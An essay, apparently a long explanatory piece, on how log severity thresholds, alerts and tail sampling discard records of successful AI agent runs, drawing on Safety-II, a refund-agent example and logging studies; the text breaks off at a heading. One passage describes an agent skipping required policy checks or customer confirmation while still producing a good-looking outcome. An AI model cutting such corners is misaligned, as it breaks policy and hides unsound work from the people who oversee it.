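# How failure-oriented logging and alerting leave successful AI work unstudied

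## What telemetry records and what Safety-II asks to study

Telemetry is the data that a running software system emits about itself. Engineers collect it mainly to learn quickly that a service has broken and to work out why, and this shapes what they store and read. A failed request often leaves a detailed record that someone examines, while a successful one may do little more than increment a counter.

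Recording mainly failures is sensible for a web server that answers the same request a million times a day. It is less obviously sensible for AI agents, which call tools and take several steps to complete a task, because two runs on similar tasks can reach the same result by different routes. Safety researchers who work on aviation and hospitals have argued since at least 2013 that organisations learn too little from work that goes well. They call their alternative Safety-II. Applying it to AI agents requires some record of ordinary, successful runs, which fault-finding telemetry may not provide.

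### The record of one refund

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a ticket, looks up the order, checks the shipping or return policy, chooses a resolution, acts and then replies. These steps follow those of a demonstration agent in the documentation of ZenML, a company that makes tools for machine-learning teams.

A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. She has mistyped the order number, so the agent's first lookup finds nothing. The agent then searches by her email address, finds two orders, and picks the one with a kettle. The store accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. The order record shows only the purchase date, which was 34 days ago, so the agent fetches the shipping record and finds that the kettle was delivered 27 days ago. It refunds $42 to her card and sends a reply. The run takes 19 seconds, and the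 customer does not write again.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies standard instrumentation code, describes telemetry in its *Observability primer* as consisting of logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message, such as a line noting that the agent issued a refund. Log messages often carry a severity label, such as DEBUG, INFO, WARN or ERROR, that determines whether the system stores or shows them. A metric aggregates numbers over a period, such as the share of refund requests per hour that end in an error. In the metrics, the kettle run adds one to the count of completed runs and one to the count of runs that took between 10 and 30 seconds, and after that nothing distinguishes it from the other runs in the same count.

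A trace records one request or agent run from start to end, and a span records one timed step within it. Here the whole refund is the root span, and the lookups, the payment and the reply are spans beneath it. In OpenTelemetry, a span has a name, its parent's identifier, start and end times, a status, and other fields, including key-value pairs called "attributes". The attributes could hold the search terms or the text of the return policy, but only if a developer, or a tool the developer installs, adds them.

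A span's status field needs to hold very little about success. OpenTelemetry's *Enum Status*, a reference page for programmers, lists three values. "Unset" is the default. "Error" comes with a field for describing the error. "Ok" means a developer or operator has validated the operation as successful, and it has no description field. If nobody at the shop has written code to set "Ok", every span of the kettle run ends as "Unset", and the only sign of success in the status field is the absence of an error. The empty lookup probably gets the same status as the others, since an order service that finds no match for a wrong number has worked correctly.

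| What happened | What the telemetry might hold |
|---|---|
| The customer mistyped the order number and the lookup found nothing | A span for the order lookup: 0.2 seconds, status "Unset" |
| The agent searched by e-mail address and chose between two orders | A span for the search; the grounds for the choice only if the system stores the model's text |
| The purchase date pointed to a late return, so the agent fetched the delivery date | Spans for the policy and shipping lookups, in order of time, with nothing to connect them |
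| The agent refunded $42 | A span and an INFO log message, besides the shop's own payment record |
| The agent replied | A span; the wording only if the attributes include it |
| The customer was satisfied, or at least silent | Nothing |

Even the data in the right-hand column may not be kept. Storage costs money, so many teams use sampling, keeping some traces and discarding the rest. Head sampling decides when a trace starts, before its outcome is known. At the 5% rate that OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* gives as an example, the kettle trace would have a one in twenty chance of being kept. Tail sampling decides after the trace ends, usually by rules about errors and slowness, and the kettle run would match neither rule. OpenTelemetry advises that a team doesn't need all of its traces if most of its requests succeed at acceptable speed. A small random sample can represent a large population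 well if the team knows each trace's chance of selection.

An alert is an automatic notice sent to a person when a measurement crosses a set limit. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running large services, sorts alerts by whether they go to a ticket queue, an e-mail address or a pager. The kettle run triggers none of them. It also makes no visible difference to a dashboard, the prebuilt page that summarises a service's main measurements. The chapter recommends that teams consider removing any signal that appears on no dashboard and feeds no alert. This advice concerns monitoring signals, and Google treats log analysis as a separate activity. Still, if a shop began counting e-mail searches after empty lookups out of curiosity, and no dashboard or alert used the count, that count would be a candidate for removal.

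### Two definitions of safety

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper for health care, argues for studying work that goes well. It uses "Safety-I" for the familiar view that safety means as few things as possible go wrong. The Safety-I method is "find and fix", in which investigators wait for a failure or identify a risk, look for the component that malfunctioned, and then eliminate the cause or put a barrier in front of it. Safety-II defines safety as having as many things as possible go right, and it pursues this by studying everyday work.

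The Safety-I definition is odd because it measures safety by its absence. A perfectly safe hospital would have no adverse events to count, so its managers would struggle to show that their efforts worked. People who run reliable services face the same problem when they have to justify their budgets.

An earlier version for air traffic management, EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), illustrates the imbalance with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Safety management examines the one failure and neglects the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel and colleagues put the failure rate in hospitals far higher, from a few percent up to 10 percent of inpatients, but successes still greatly outnumber failures. The imbalance alone proves little, because the successes could all be alike, in which case there may be nothing to learn from them.

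The argument therefore rests on the claim that workers adjust their work to present conditions because procedures never cover every situation. Some publicly funded health systems have over 2,000 policies technically in force, and staff who applied all of them continuously would bring the system to a halt. Workers instead compensate for missing information or time, or rearrange a task around an interruption. Hollnagel and colleagues distinguish "work-as-imagined", the version in the procedures, from "work-as-done". Adjustments are approximate because the pressures that make them necessary also prevent anyone from perfecting them. They are usually good enough, but occasionally several of them combine badly and someone gets hurt.

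If this is right, the same everyday adjustments produce both success and failure. An investigator who reads only failures will find adjustments in them, conclude that these were the cause, and recommend stricter compliance. Stricter compliance may then prevent the adjustments that made the work succeed on other occasions.

Suppose the refund agent completes 10,000 runs, 20 of them refund the wrong order, and 12 of those 20 involved a search by e-mail address. Reviewers who studied only the 20 failures would find the search in 60% of them and might well recommend banning it. If 6,000 of all runs used the search, the error rate is 0.2% with it (12 in 6,000) and 0.2% without it (8 in 4,000), so the search makes no difference. If only 2,000 runs used it, the rates are 0.6% and 0.1%, and the search looks six times as risky. The 20 failures are identical in both cases, so reviewers need a record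 of the successful runs to know which case they are in. Even the higher rate would not settle whether to ban the search, because many of the runs that used it did so after an empty lookup and would otherwise have ended with no refund.

Hollnagel and colleagues present the two views as complementary, since many adverse events are simple enough for find-and-fix. They advise looking at what goes right, but also warn readers to remain sensitive to the possibility of failure. Some safety researchers doubt how much successes can teach.

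Applying Safety-II to an AI agent goes beyond the white paper. The paper treats technological components as either functioning or failing, and people as the ones who adjust and absorb the variation that machines cannot handle. The EUROCONTROL version states more bluntly that designers build technological systems to have little or no variability in performance. An AI agent fits this division poorly because it is software, yet its search by e-mail address is a reasonable example of compensating for missing information. An agent's variation may support good results as a nurse's does, or it may be partly noise, and nobody can tell which without records of ordinary runs.

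### How to study work that goes well

The white paper covers method only briefly, telling safety managers to leave their desks and meetings and go where clinical work happens. *Finding What Goes Right* gives more practical instructions. It is a guide on the website of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), Hollnagel's technique for modelling how the parts of a job depend on one another. The guide uses interviews as the primary source and field observation as a secondary one. The interviewer first studies the rules and recent history of the workplace, then talks to people where they do the job. The interviewer asks what people do when information is missing or time is short, whether they ever adapt the activity to the situation, and what they have learned to put up with. The guide suggests interviewing two people at once, since they often discover that they do the same job quite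 differently.

Some hospitals have tried studying work that goes well. *Application of Safety-II Principles* (Venkatesan, Helak and Sousane, 2024) describes a "success cause analysis" at New York Health and Hospitals, which applies the methods of accident investigation to good outcomes as well as bad ones. At Inova Health System, 15 to 20 staff from different disciplines meet for three hours to examine how a process really runs, whether or not an incident has occurred. Two of the essay's authors introduced the practice there. The essay's evidence of benefit is weak. For one exercise at the University of Pennsylvania, in which surgical staff each named a safe act from their daily practice, the evidence is participants' reports that it changed what they did.

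Software companies seem to have done less. In *The normal work of creating reliability* (Surfing Complexity, April 2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, said he knew of no reliability organisation at a technology company that spends time on understanding normal work, though some may do it without writing about it. The closest practice he could name was the shadowing that new employees do, and even engineers who favour Safety-II mostly try to improve incident investigations. He attributes this to scarce attention, because organisations take it as permission to focus elsewhere when all the indicators are green. He compares studying people's adaptations only in incidents to studying lottery winners to learn how to win, when many more losers behaved the same way.

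This comes from one well-placed practitioner's knowledge of his field, not from a survey of companies. A commenter on the post who works on the incident tool Runframe made a similar observation about postmortems, the reports teams write after an incident. These reports usually have a section on what went well, but in the commenter's experience nobody fills it in seriously.

Hochstein also thinks field observation is hard in software because people do most of their work alone at a computer, and he expects interviews to be more useful. AI agents are generally easier to observe than to interview. An agent's tool calls and messages all pass through software that could store them, so an observer could in principle see the whole course of the work. A finished run can't be interviewed, and a new session with the same model typically has no memory of it.

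### Three ways to lose a success

Observers may lack information about successful work for three reasons that are easy to confuse. A system may store traces for a smaller share of successes than of failures. It may also record successes in less detail, as when an error includes a description but a span without errors has only a name and a duration. Finally, people may not look at what the system has recorded.

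Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Hochstein's testimony is about what people pay attention to and doesn't establish what companies store. A company could keep every agent run in full and read only the ones that drew complaints. Another could keep one run in a hundred, chosen at random, and have someone read them every week, which would serve Safety-II far better. For agents, the opposite of the claim about detail could even be true, since a long successful run may produce many more spans than one that crashed at its second step. The remedies also differ, since retention depends on sampling rules, detail on instrumentation, and attention on staff time.

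All three claims depend on what counts as a success, and telemetry is weak evidence of it. The absence of an error mark shows only that no component reported a fault. Google counts a response with a success code but the wrong content as an error, and notes that only end-to-end tests can detect the wrong content. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly distinguishes the transcript from the outcome in its guidance on testing agents. The transcript is the complete record of a trial, including tool calls and intermediate results, while the outcome is the final state of the environment. An agent may say at the end of a trial that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

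A good outcome also does not show that the process was sound. The conference site AI Engineer describes how an agent can leave a correct reservation record without asking for the customer's explicit confirmation, which policy requires. This matters especially for Safety-II because Hollnagel and colleagues trace many adverse outcomes to shortcuts that accumulate while results are still good. If a refund agent skipped the policy and shipping lookups and paid out the $42, the payment record, reply and count of completed runs would be the same. The trace would be shorter, and the faster run would look like an improvement on a chart of response times.

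## Severity levels and alert rules in ordinary software

Developers give each log message a severity level, and whoever runs the software sets the lowest level to keep. These choices determine how much of a successful run is recorded. Alert rules then determine whether a person looks at any of that record. Engineers developed these practices for ordinary software, years before anyone deployed AI agents.

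### The syslog scale

Syslog is a protocol for sending event messages between machines, and its severity scale resembles those of most logging tools. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009) lists eight levels, with the lowest number for the most severe.

| Code | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Emergency | nobody can use the system |
| 1 | Alert | someone has to act at once |
| 2 | Critical | a critical fault |
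| 3 | Error | an ordinary error |
| 4 | Warning | a sign of possible trouble |
| 5 | Notice | a normal event that is worth noticing |
| 6 | Informational | routine information |
| 7 | Debug | detail for debugging |

Five of the eight levels (0 to 4) are for problems of varying severity. Of the other three, Debug is named for finding faults, and Notice is the closest fit for a remarkable success. A developer can use the scale to distinguish a minor fault from a disaster, but would normally log both a routine refund and an ingenious one as Informational.

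The count is only suggestive, since problems may have more labels simply because their urgency varies more. Gerhards calls the severity values "not normative but often used", and messages at any level can include structured data. The standard also does not cover storage, so nothing in syslog itself discards a message because a run went well. A receiver must accept messages of up to 480 bytes and should accept up to 2,048, but it may cut or discard any message longer than it supports. A model's explanation of one decision can easily exceed 2,048 bytes, about 350 words of English, so this limit could affect AI agents' logs whether or not the run succeeded.

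### One successful run at three thresholds

*Characterizing Logging Practices in Open-Source Software* (Yuan, Park and Zhou, 2012) explains that a system that logs at a less critical level also logs everything more critical. A threshold of INFO therefore keeps INFO, WARN and ERROR messages, and a threshold of DEBUG keeps DEBUG messages as well.

Suppose the developer of the refund agent wrote ten log messages along the path that the kettle run took. With the threshold at DEBUG, the log would look like this:

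```
10:14:02 INFO  refund run started, ticket 5821
10:14:03 DEBUG ticket read, 412 characters
10:14:05 DEBUG order lookup, number 77310, 0 matches
10:14:07 DEBUG order search by e-mail address, 2 matches
10:14:10 DEBUG order 77130 selected, purchased 34 days ago
10:14:11 DEBUG return policy read, 30 days from delivery
10:14:13 DEBUG shipping record read, delivered 27 days ago
10:14:17 INFO  refund issued, order 77130, $42.00
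10:14:20 DEBUG reply sent, 96 words
10:14:21 INFO  refund run completed, 19 s
```

At INFO, three lines remain:

```
10:14:02 INFO  refund run started, ticket 5821
10:14:17 INFO  refund issued, order 77130, $42.00
10:14:21 INFO  refund run completed, 19 s
```

At WARN, the run leaves no lines at all.

The INFO version shows that a refund happened but omits the mistyped number, the choice between two orders and the check on the delivery date. If the customer had typed the right number, the agent would have produced the same three lines, except for a shorter duration.

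A failed run also loses its DEBUG lines, because a threshold applies to each message regardless of the run's outcome. If the payment service had refused the refund, the INFO log might also have had three lines, but one would have been an ERROR message describing the refusal. That message would also appear in a log set to WARN.

The developer's choice of severity level also affects what the log keeps. If she had labelled the empty lookup WARN, the strictest threshold would keep only the line about that lookup from the kettle run and omit the recovery. A reader would probably think the run had failed.

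Yuan and colleagues examined four widely used servers and recorded the default threshold of each. Their counts are of log messages in the source code:

| Server | Default threshold | Messages in the code | Messages that can print at the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache httpd (web server) | WARN | 1,838 | 1,100 (60%) |
| OpenSSH (remote login) | INFO | 3,407 | 2,241 (66%) |
| PostgreSQL (database) | WARN | 6,052 | 5,818 (96%) |
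| Squid (web cache) | INFO | 3,474 | 1,268 (36%) |

Citing their earlier work, they report that open-source software in its default production setting typically logs only errors, plus a few book-keeping messages that make up less than 10%. Teams mostly use the more verbose levels in testing before release. So by default, two of the four servers would treat the kettle run as the WARN threshold does, and the other two would keep something like the three-line version. Some logging happens outside the severity system. Apache, for instance, also writes one line per request to a separate access log, whether or not the request succeeded.

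### Where developers place log statements

Developers write many log messages about normal work, which a severity threshold can then discard. In *Where Do Developers Log?*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2014) analysed two Microsoft online services containing 23,502 and 95,340 log statements, and surveyed 54 of the company's developers. They sorted 100 statements by hand and then wrote rules to classify the rest automatically. Statements about normal execution made up 47% of the total in one service and 61% in the other. The rest recorded unexpected situations, such as exceptions and failed checks.

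This is evidence that developers don't log only failures. In one of the study's examples, an installer logs whether it found an existing database and skipped the installation, or found none and went ahead with it. A similar log statement in the refund agent would record its switch to searching by e-mail address.

However, the percentages depend on how the rules classify code. A logging statement that follows a check on a returned value counts as recording an unexpected situation, so a message about the kettle run's empty lookup would probably be counted that way even though the run succeeded. Developers also use messages about normal execution to find faults. According to Fu and colleagues, they first locate an error from the messages about unexpected situations, then trace its cause through the messages about normal execution. About 96% of the surveyed developers considered logs a primary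 source for diagnosing problems.

The study's findings on recovery matter more for Safety-II. When a step in a program throws an exception, a "catch block" contains the code that deals with it. Only 42% of the catch blocks in the first service and 30% in the second contained a log statement. The researchers read 70 unlogged blocks from the first service to find out why:

- In 29, later code decided whether to log.
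- In 32, the exception was not critical.
- In 9, the program recovered, by retrying or by going around the failed operation.

In one example of recovery, a program fails to interpret a web address, assumes that the user left off "http://", adds it and tries again. A clerk who did the same would be making an adjustment, but the program logs no message, so nobody could find the adjustment in the log at any severity threshold. Nine blocks are a small sample, but 31% of the surveyed developers also chose recoverability as a common reason for not logging.

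Developers also improve logs in response to failures. Yuan and colleagues studied several years of changes to logging code and found that developers had corrected 36% of the 14,771 messages at least once as an afterthought, rather than merely to match a change in the surrounding code. In one case, a PostgreSQL user reported an error message about a text-encoding setting. The developers could not reproduce the problem and resolved it only after several exchanges with the user. They then changed the message to include the value that the program had failed to assign. Of 2,480 such corrections to the variables in messages, 62% added a variable. Successful runs rarely prompt developers to make these changes, because nobody is struggling to explain what happened.

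Of the 2,389 afterthoughts that changed a severity level, 72% involved an error level before or after the change. The other 677 moved ordinary messages between non-error levels. Most of these did not affect the default log, but 160 made a message visible by default and 113 hid one, so developers do not steadily remove normal events from production logs. PostgreSQL's developers hid one such message after users complained about excessive output. They had originally made it visible because it came from new code that might contain bugs.

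AI systems now write some of this logging code. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents with 3,276 by humans, from 81 open-source projects. In 58.4% of the projects they could compare, agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than humans did. Agents matched humans fairly well on error messages and on logging in exception-handling blocks, but logged less where programs usually record normal work. Humans used the INFO level more in 24.7% of projects and placed more log statements inside loops in 32.5%. A manual inspection suggested that part of the gap arose because humans more often wrote messages confirming that an operation had completed.

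Ouatiti and colleagues conclude that current models use logging mainly to capture failures. Their data support a weaker claim, since in about three quarters of projects agents used INFO at least as much as humans did. The agents also ran on models that are now old, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Other evidence weighs against their conclusion. *Automated File-Level Logging Generation for Machine Learning Applications using LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and, according to Ouatiti and colleagues, found an over-logging rate of nearly 83%, often from redundant statements at the start or end of functions. Such statements would record ordinary execution, though not very informatively.

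Coding agents may not log successful work even when a team asks them to. In the study, 36 pull requests came from projects whose instruction files called for agents to add logging, and only 3 of them followed the instructions. Some agents may never have received the files. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks that reject code without the required log statements.

### The rule of silence

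Unix programmers have long had an explicit norm about reporting success. *Philosophy*, the first chapter of Eric Raymond's *The Art of Unix Programming*, calls it the Rule of Silence: "When a program has nothing surprising to say, it should say nothing." For example, the Unix command that copies a file prints nothing when the copy succeeds. Under the next rule in the list, the Rule of Repair, programs should repair what they can, but fail noisily and as soon as possible when they must fail. A program that follows both rules would recover from problems quietly and report only those it could not fix, much as in the unlogged recoveries at Microsoft.

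LINFO's *The Rule of Silence* explains that programs should stay quiet because their users' attention and concentration are valuable. It also words the rule more loosely, allowing output that is interesting or useful as well as surprising. An account of how an agent found the right order could qualify.

The rule of silence applies most clearly to what a program shows on a screen. A program can print nothing to its user and still write a full record to a file. Raymond also lists a Rule of Transparency, which is to design programs so that people can inspect them easily. The rule of silence is therefore no reason to delete records of success, though a developer who has learned to value quiet programs may not think to write them.

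### What reaches a person

Engineers who run large services face the same problem of attention, with far more data. The first two purposes of monitoring that Google's *Monitoring* lists are to alert people to conditions that need attention, and to investigate and diagnose them. Google's earlier chapter on distributed systems recommends that a team that can measure only four things about a service should choose the "four golden signals":

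- **Latency** is the time that a request takes. Teams should separate successful requests from failed ones, because a quick failure would make the service look faster than it is.
- **Traffic** is the demand on the service, such as requests per second.
- **Errors** are the rate of requests that fail.
- **Saturation** is how full the service is, measured on its scarcest resource, such as memory.

Successful runs contribute to all four signals, and each run slightly lowers the error rate, but none of the signals shows how the agent reached its result.

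A page, an alert that interrupts someone at work or wakes them at night, must meet a much stricter test. Google asks whether the rule behind it detects an urgent condition that someone can act on and that users notice or soon will. Every page should require a person to think and concern a new problem. A successful run fails this test by definition. An unusual success fails it too, since Google tells teams never to trigger an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in narrow security work. Yet strange runs that end well are among those that someone studying everyday work would most want to see.

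Google calls signals that no dashboard or alert uses "candidates for removal", but doesn't instruct teams to delete them. Its stated concern is that complexity can make a monitoring system fragile and hard to change, not storage cost. A shop could keep its count of e-mail searches by adding it to a dashboard, which would take a few minutes. A written record of how each search went would be harder to keep this way, because a description doesn't fit naturally on a chart.

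### What a 99.9% success rate leaves out

Suppose the shop's agent handles 200,000 refund runs a month, and 200 of them end in an error. Its success rate is

(200,000 − 200) / 200,000 = 0.999, or 99.9%.

In March, 10% of the successful runs needed the search by e-mail address. At the start of April the shop redesigns its receipts, and the new layout cuts off the last digit of many order numbers. The share of successful runs that need the search rises to 40%. The agent handles the change, so errors stay at 200 and the success rate is again 99.9%.

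The golden signals would barely change. Traffic is the same. If a search takes 2.5 seconds, the mean duration of a successful run rises by 0.75 seconds (30% of 2.5), which is easy to miss when runs take about 19 seconds. Google suggests grouping durations into ranges that grow by a factor of about three, which would put runs of 16.5 and 19 seconds in the same range, 10 to 30 seconds. The order service receives about 60,000 extra searches, or 1.4 a minute. In an INFO log, the April runs have the same three lines as the March runs.

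The shop now depends on the e-mail search for about 80,000 refunds a month without knowing it. If the search broke, those runs would fail, and only then would the shop get its first alert. A count of searches would have revealed the change in the first days of April. Even someone with no interest in Safety-II would want that count, because it gives warning of a failure.

A success rate based on uptime contains even less information. A service with 99.9% annual uptime is down for no more than about nine hours a year, and Google considers it unnecessary to test such a service more than once or twice a minute. At one test a minute, about 525 of the year's 525,600 tests can fail without breaching that target. Each of the others records only that the service returned a success code.

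A figure like 99.9% works well for showing a manager whether the service is as reliable as users were promised. The calculation counts every success but doesn't describe any of them.

### The designers' case

The main argument for keeping successes out of sight is that engineers have limited attention. Engineers who receive too many pages begin to skim or ignore them, and then miss the real ones. Google gives the example of Bigtable, its internal storage service. Many years ago, the team's target was based on average performance, but the slowest 5% of requests were often far slower than the rest, which worsened the average. Engineers received e-mail alerts as the service approached its limit and pages when it crossed it. They spent so much time sorting through them that they often missed the few problems that affected users. The team turned off the e-mail alerts and temporarily loosened the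 target, basing it on the response time that 75% of requests stayed within. With fewer alerts to handle, the engineers had time to repair the underlying faults, and the service improved.

Monitoring also takes staff. A Google reliability team of 10 to 12 people typically has one or sometimes two members whose main job is to build and maintain its monitoring. Google's teams avoid any arrangement that requires someone to watch a screen for problems.

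Logging also has drawbacks. One of the Microsoft services that Fu and colleagues studied produced about 2 gigabytes of logs per machine per day. Writing logs uses processor time, developers have to maintain the logging code, and trivial messages can hide important ones. *An Empirical Study on Logging Evolution On Stack Overflow* (2026) describes the choice of level as a trade-off between complete data and performance. Logging can even do damage. Yuan and colleagues describe a log statement in Squid that could corrupt the program's state, and one in Apache that recorded text sent by clients and so exposed the server to attack. The developers removed both.

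The argument about attention is convincing for pages and e-mail alerts. Engineers don't need to be woken for a successful refund, and an alert for every unusual success would repeat the Bigtable team's mistake. The argument is much weaker against reading records later, because this interrupts no one. Google itself favours better tools for analysis after the event, and notes that observations over months or years can tolerate occasional missing samples. Reading records still takes hours that a team could spend on known faults.

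The storage argument gets stronger as volume grows. The ten lines of the kettle run take about 500 bytes, so a full DEBUG log of 200,000 such runs a month would be about 100 megabytes, far less than one machine of the Microsoft service wrote in a day. Storing the model's text as well might take 50 kilobytes per run, or 10 gigabytes a month, which that machine would have written in five days. For a shop of this size, storage is a poor reason to discard successful runs. It is a much better reason for a service that answers 100,000 requests a second, whose requests are also more likely to resemble each other. The security argument holds at any volume, and it is stronger for an agent that reads customers' messages than for a program that logs only its own state.

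Yuan and colleagues suggest a compromise called adaptive logging, in which a program records the first, second, fourth and eighth occurrence of a message, and so on. If 200,000 runs triggered a message in the first month, the log would keep 18 copies. This saves nearly all the space and keeps some ordinary events, but it heavily favours the earliest ones. The last copy in that month would come from run 131,072 and the next from run 262,144, so the log would not record a change in how the agent worked between those two runs. To find out what ordinary runs looked like in April, the shop would need a sample spread evenly over the month.

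## Trace sampling that keeps errors and thins out successes

Head sampling would give the shop such a sample, because it selects runs at random throughout the month, whether they later succeed or fail.

Engineers looking for faults dislike sampling that ignores whether a request failed. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, report that Jaeger, an open-source tracing system, keeps 0.1% of traces by default, and that some production systems keep as few as 0.001%. At 0.1%, a team whose service had 1,000 errors last month should expect to have a trace of one of them.

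Tail sampling solves this problem by waiting for the outcome, but it can then discard a whole run because nothing went wrong in it. Severity levels don't introduce this bias, since a log threshold of INFO removes the same kinds of message from good and bad runs.

### How a tail sampler reaches its decision

OpenTelemetry's tail sampler is part of the Collector, a program that receives telemetry from applications, processes it and forwards it to storage. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), the component's manual, describes a procedure with four steps:

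1. The collector holds incoming spans in memory and groups them by trace. By default it has room for 50,000 traces, and when that is full, each new trace pushes out the oldest.
2. It waits, by default for 30 seconds. The wait has a fixed length because another span could always arrive, so the collector can't be sure that a trace has finished.
3. It applies the team's policies. A policy is a rule that tests the trace, for instance for an error status, a long duration or a particular attribute. A policy can also select a random percentage of traces.
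4. It keeps or drops the trace. A match with a "drop" policy removes it. Otherwise, one match with any other policy is enough to keep it, and a trace that matches no policy is lost.

The collector therefore deletes any trace it has no reason to keep. The application has already recorded every span of the kettle run and sent it over the network before the collector drops it, so the deletion saves only the resources needed afterwards, mainly storage. Recording and sending spans can take a lot of computing resources. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenTelemetry's tail sampling halved the number of requests that the application could handle. They also estimate that tail sampling needs 100 times the collector capacity of head sampling at 1%.

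The fixed wait suits web requests better than agents. With the 10-second wait in the manual's examples, the collector would decide whether to keep the kettle run before the agent had issued the refund. If the payment service then failed, the error would arrive too late to affect that decision.

Longer runs can be split up. Once a trace is no longer in the collector's memory, the collector by default treats any further spans as a new trace and applies the policies again. The random policy gives the same result each time because it depends only on the trace's identifier, but the error policy may not. The collector could therefore keep only the stretches of an hour-long agent run that contained errors, even if the agent recovered from all of them and finished the job. The shop could avoid this with a longer wait. It has a new run about every 13 seconds, so an hour's wait would hold fewer than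 300 runs in memory at once, though each would use more memory than a typical web request.

### OpenTelemetry's advice

In 2022 OpenTelemetry published a blog post with an example tail sampler configuration that keeps every trace with an error status and a random 25% of the rest. OpenTelemetry introduces sampling in the post by asking "do you really need all that data?" if most requests return 200, the web's status code for success, and finish without errors or delay. It answers that a team needs only the right sample.

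The post says a team could delete the random sampling policy and keep only traces with errors, but that a random sample can reveal other problems and give a broader view of how the software behaves. It also tells teams to ask what the baseline for a healthy request looks like, but a team that kept only errors could not answer this from its traces.

OpenTelemetry's current guidance is more specific. It suggests considering sampling if a system produces 1,000 or more traces per second, or if most traces show healthy traffic with little variation. Teams may want to avoid sampling, it says, if they produce only tens of small traces per second or fewer. The shop produces about one trace every 13 seconds, so on volume alone it has no reason to sample, although an agent's traces may not be small. The condition about variation is harder to apply, because a team can't tell how much its successful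 runs vary until it looks at some of them.

Companies that sell tracing tools give similar advice. SigNoz documents a configuration that keeps errors, traces longer than one second, and 5% of everything else "as a baseline". Arize, whose tools trace AI applications, gives the example of keeping traces with errors, specific attributes or high latency, plus a sample of the rest. Teams that trace agents would have to adapt such rules, because nearly any run in which a model takes several steps would count as slow under SigNoz's limit, including the 19-second kettle run. If a team raised the limit to a minute, the policy would keep every run over the limit but only 5% of the quick, efficient ones.

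### An archive of 5,950 runs

Suppose the refund agent has completed 100,000 runs and 1% of them contain an error. The sampler keeps every run with an error and a random 5% of the rest. Assume for now that a run with an error is a failure and a run without one is a success.

| | All runs | Runs in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 (17%) |
| Successes | 99,000 (99%) | about 4,950 (83%) |
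| Total | 100,000 | about 5,950 |

An engineer who opened traces from this archive at random would find a failure about one time in six. The agent fails only one time in a hundred, so the archive would make it look less reliable than it is.

Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 failures included a search by e-mail address. As with the 20 wrong refunds in the earlier example, the meaning of this 30% depends on how often successful runs used the search:

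| Successes that used the search | Such successes in the archive | Error rate with the search | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 248 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | about 1,485 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 60% | about 2,970 | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The archive contains enough successes to tell these cases apart. In a random sample of 4,950 successes, the share that used the search would usually be within about 1.3 percentage points of the true figure.

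Keeping all the errors and some of the successes is a good design for questions like this. Medical researchers studying a rare disease do much the same when they compare every patient they can find with a sample of healthy people. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (Ertl, 2021) recommends collecting errors and slow calls at higher rates than normal events to make estimates more precise. A random 6% of all runs would use about as much storage as the archive but contain only about 60 failures.

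The design works much less well for finding rare good practices. Suppose that in 0.1% of successful runs, or 99 runs, the agent notices that the shop charged a customer twice and refunds both payments. The archive would hold about five of those runs, whereas it would hold all 99 if they had shared an unusual error instead.

Five examples may show that the practice exists, but they are too few to show when it works. Someone also has to find them among 4,950 successes, most of which have nothing to do with double charges. A rarer practice may leave no examples. If it appeared in only ten runs, there would be a 60% chance that the sampler had discarded all ten.

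Sampling also frustrates people who want a particular run, such as a support worker answering a complaint about it. Alibaba's engineers looked for discarded traces often enough that the company tried to keep some record of every request.

### Weighting the traces that remain

The engineer can correct the proportions in the archive if she knows each trace's chance of survival. She counts each trace as one divided by that probability, which OpenTelemetry calls its adjusted count. A failure that the sampler was certain to keep counts once, and a success from the 5% sample counts 20 times:

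1,000 × 1 + 4,950 × 20 = 100,000

This restores the true total and the error rate of 1%. The same method works for the e-mail search. If 5% of successes used it, the archive would hold 300 failures and about 248 successes that used the search. The weighted total would be 300 + 248 × 20 = 5,260, close to the true number of 5,250.

OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specifies how to make the random choice so that this probability is known. Each trace has a random number R, usually the last 56 bits of its identifier, so R can take any of 2⁵⁶ values (about 72 quadrillion). A sampler that should keep a proportion p of traces calculates a rejection threshold T:

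T = (1 − p) × 2⁵⁶

It keeps the trace if R is at least T and drops it otherwise. When p is 5%, T is 0.95 × 2⁵⁶, so the sampler rejects the lowest 95% of the possible values. It then writes T into the traces it keeps. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* gives the formula for turning the threshold back into a weight:

adjusted count = 2⁵⁶ / (2⁵⁶ − T)

For the 5% sample, this is 2⁵⁶ / (0.05 × 2⁵⁶) = 1 / 0.05 = 20.

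The project calls this method consistent probability sampling because every service that handles a request compares its own threshold with the same R. In an example from OpenTelemetry's 2025 update on sampling, a website's front end keeps all its spans, a storage service keeps one in 10, and a cache keeps one in 1,000. Any R high enough for the cache is also high enough for the storage service, so one trace in 1,000 is complete. If the storage service and the cache chose randomly and independently, only one trace in 10,000 would be complete.

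Software support for these weights is recent. The 2022 post warned that OpenTelemetry did not pass on the information needed to correct counts, so storage systems would calculate wrong totals from a 25% sample. The specification now covers this, though the project still labels it "Development". The tail sampler has been able to write thresholds since version 0.154.0, according to a catalogue entry for OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor*, but teams have to switch this feature on. It is new, since the earlier version 0.152.0 dates from May 2026. Honeycomb, another tracing company, is donating an adaptive sampler that varies its rates between kinds of request and records the threshold each time.

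A team without these features could assign the weights by hand. In the example, it would count every trace with an error once and every other trace 20 times. It would need to know the sampling rate in force when the collector received each trace, so it should keep old versions of its configuration.

### What weighting cannot restore

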